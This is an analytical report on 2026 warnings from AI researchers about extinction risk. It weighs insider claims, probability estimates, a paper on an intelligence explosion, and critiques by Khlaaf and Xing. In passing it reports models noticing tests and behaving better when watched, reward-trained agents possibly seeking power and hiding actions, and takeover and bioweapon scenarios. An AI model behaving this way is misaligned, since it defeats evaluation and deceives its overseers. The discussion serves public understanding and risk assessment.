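Jacob Coxon, one of the July signatories, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that AI developers sincerely thought their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not call it fake.

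Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes posts in which he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

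Coxon's claim was mainly about what his colleagues believed, which they could confirm. When Russell reported in 2015 that senior researchers were privately worried, outsiders had only his word for it. This time several of the researchers posted under their own names. Their posts are strong evidence of what Anthropic's safety researchers think, but much weaker evidence that the researchers are right.

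The *Los Angeles Times* correctly gave the timeframe as "within the next decade" in its article, but wrote "this decade" in the summary at the top, which makes the date about six years earlier.

### What the insiders knew and what they stood to lose

Employees see new models before the public does, and they see how much of their own work the models have taken over. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models detecting when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Such a model may behave better during a test than afterwards.

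Gaydio quotes Hubinger as saying that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. An insider is better placed to judge how quickly that is approaching. But nobody has worked with a superintelligent machine, so Hubinger's views on how one would behave have to rest on arguments that outsiders can also read.

Insiders can also be wrong about how fast AI will advance. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, thinks that programmers who build something new are tempted to expect limitless progress. If he is right, working closely with the technology both informs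 and distorts their judgment.

Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by raising the company's value. Giving up the shares makes his warning more credible, but he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he gave up less than someone who abandons years of shares. He also still owned equity in OpenAI, which might gain value if his warning advertised the power of AI but would probably lose value if it led to a ban. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he revealed no misconduct. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that competition would eventually make it do so.

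Hubinger arguably took the greater risk, since he kept his job after publicly saying his employer had no plan. But according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people widely described his post as either a terrible gaffe or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Other sceptics suspect the big companies want regulation that would keep out new competitors, or an excuse to spend less on data centres.

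These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't prove much because they could apply to any statement. If optimism and pessimism about AI are both sales pitches, nothing an employee could say would count as sincere. What people give up, such as Coxon's shares, is a better guide to their sincerity.

Shared culture is a more serious problem for the advocates. Hubinger, Marks and Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", all did safety research at the same company. They presumably read the same papers and talk to each other every week. People who fear AI are also more likely to apply for such jobs. Marks's remark about senior staff could mean that those who see the most worry the most, but it could equally mean that the people who founded Anthropic because they were worried now hold its senior posts. The three endorsements are stronger evidence than one would be, but much weaker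 than three independent ones.

### Hinton's support

When asked about the danger on the BBC's *Newsnight* that week, Hinton said that a one-in-ten risk of human extinction in the next ten years "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. He had earlier told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess, a criticism LeCun also makes.

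Hinton had been giving odds of 10% to 20% for some time, so he had not changed his mind. He also seems to have been agreeing with Hubinger's number rather than offering a new one. Someone who already knew Hinton's views therefore learned very little about the risk from the interview.

The interview made the warning more credible to everyone else. Television viewers had no reason to believe Coxon, but many would listen to Hinton, a Nobel laureate. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, puts the pioneers first and does not name Coxon. Hinton's support allowed a news editor to present a claim from a post on X as the view of a leading scientist.

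Hinton's support cannot explain the size of Coxon's original audience, however. The post had over 115 million views by 9 September, the day before Chivers reported that support. X counts a view each time it displays a post, whether or not anyone reads it. Axios wrote that Hubinger's reply had made the warning "vastly more explosive".

Coxon's standing does not explain the reaction to his post either. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with the post of Jan Leike, a more senior researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma drew about a million when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Coxon's post caused the uproar,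 even though Pachocki surely has more authority than a researcher four months into a job.

Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they encounter it. False warnings can spread this way as easily as true ones, so Coxon's enormous audience is not evidence that he was right.

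### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano gave his support on 9 September, in a statement about joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the industry in general was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he did not repeat Coxon's accusations against particular companies.

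Christiano argues that AI may soon automate AI research, which could produce superintelligence within months. He also argues that companies train their agents to maximize reward, which could motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. This is close to Russell's argument, but Christiano could cite the summer's incidents as evidence that the danger from this kind of training was no longer only theoretical.

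### Amodei's essay and the paper of 28 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

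A company gives up more by letting outsiders watch its work than by having its chief executive sign a statement, so the promise is better evidence of sincerity than the signatures executives gave in 2023. The other two steps would slow the companies down much more, and they depend on competitors and governments.

Twenty-two researchers addressed the same danger in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September. They included Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Andrew Barto and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, but not LeCun. Another was Eric Horvitz, whose AAAI panel had reported in 2009 "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. His participation does not necessarily mean he now thinks one is likely, because the paper treats it as an uncertain possibility that governments should prepare for.

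A few thousand people now work on the most advanced models. If AI systems could do that work, companies could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions more workers. But InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek account of the paper, notes that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent this.

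An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation also needs 20% more work than the last, they take 12 months, then 7.2, then 4.3, and infinitely many generations would fit into 30 months. In practice, a shortage of chips or something else would stop this. If each generation instead needs three times as much work as the last, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows despite the automation.

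Researchers don't know which case is closer to the truth, and much of the evidence comes from the companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development in August with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% in March. Anthropic acknowledged in its post on the measurement that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The paper's proposals would help, since they include auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports on how much research is automated.

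The authors signed in a personal capacity, and the affiliations they gave don't always reveal their interests. Dawn Song appears on the paper as a Berkeley professor, but she had signed the July statement as a vice-president at Meta. The suspicion of a commercial motive still fits Barto and Bengio poorly, as it did in 2023.

### Falsifiability and pathogens

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the predictions cannot be tested. In a CNN article republished by Scripps News, she said that scientific claims need to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Hubinger's forecast of a 10% chance is hard to refute, because it would be consistent with everyone being alive in 2036.

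Given access, outsiders could check part of the argument by measuring whether AI is automating research and whether progress speeds up as a result. If companies automated nearly all of their research and progress did not speed up, that would seriously weaken Christiano's argument. Khlaaf's objection is strongest against the last step, from superintelligence to extinction, which has no such test.

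Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, disputed a scenario that advocates often suggest, in which an AI kills everyone with an engineered virus. He compared making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right or the whole thing collapses. If designing such viruses were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. He also pointed out that plans for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws and controls on supplies keep the weapons rare.

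Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, replied that a machine could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Nate Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory. Neither of them addressed Xing's point that the biology itself usually fails, except by assuming that a superintelligent machine would be much better at biology than people are.

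Soares accepts that assumption openly. He says the worry is about an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and invent its own weapons, so the details of any one plan do not matter. Xing calls this "handwaving" and wants legislators to demand a chain of physical evidence. Xing has a good case against any law that rests on a particular story about a virus. But his evidence concerns what is difficult for people and current machines, so it cannot show what a far more capable machine could do. Anyone who finds superintelligence itself implausible does not need the argument about biology.

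### Legislators and the public

Legislators' statements give some direct evidence of who or what influenced them. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot". In *STATEMENT* (2026), his endorsement of the July letter, Congressman Gottheimer cited both the incidents and the warnings from "the people building them". In Britain the former minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments when he called for an international treaty.

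The employees influenced some politicians, though others were already worried. Senator Bernie Sanders had asked company heads in August to pause. The clearest change after Coxon's post was that alarm spread across party lines. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", though President Trump continued to dismiss it.

*Politico* commissioned a poll a few days later. Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results:

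| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Should development continue? | 48% said AI is "good enough" and wanted a pause to reduce risks; 31% wanted to continue because of the benefits |
| Do AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity mean it? | About half said they do; 26% called it marketing |

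The people who answered "almost certain" went far beyond what Hubinger and Hinton had said, so they were not simply repeating the experts. The wording of the second question may have raised support for a pause, because it also appealed to people who were just satisfied with the AI they had. The poll cannot show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, because there are no answers to the same questions from before 8 September. In the poll, twice as many Americans believed the speakers were sincere as thought they were selling something.

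Researchers apparently changed less, since the Cybernews poll in October found no clear surge in concern among them.

### Christiano's estimates in November

Christiano returned to the subject in November with three public talks, the Hinton Lectures. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presented them as a cautious man's warning. The word "finally" is misleading, because Christiano had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ten years earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also interviewed him in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), and by December Christiano had given several different numbers.

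| Speaker | Event | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Ten years |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 4% | One year |
| Christiano, September | The same | 15% | Three years |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 | One year |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover, if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% | Not given |

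Christiano's "4%" in September and "1 in 3" in November measure different things, so they don't show that he became eight times as worried in ten weeks. The September figure takes into account everything he expects people to do about the risk. The November figure assumes that nobody slows down, and it is the chance that a machine *could* overthrow the government, not that it would.

Christiano's September figures imply that he expects the danger to grow. If people have a 96% chance of getting through the first year and an 85% chance of getting through all three, their chance of getting through the last two, having survived the first, is 0.85 ÷ 0.96, or about 89%. The risk therefore averages about 6% a year over those two years, compared with 4% in the first. Christiano warned that he had no model behind the numbers and meant them only to show roughly how big he thought the problem was.

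*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two long-standing critics of environmental doom-saying, rejects this way of talking about risk. They claim no special knowledge of AI, but they learned from their experience with climate change and nuclear power to distrust precise-looking probabilities and instead examine each path to a catastrophe. Xing also wanted each path examined, and Christiano had partly done this by spending his second lecture on how a takeover might happen.
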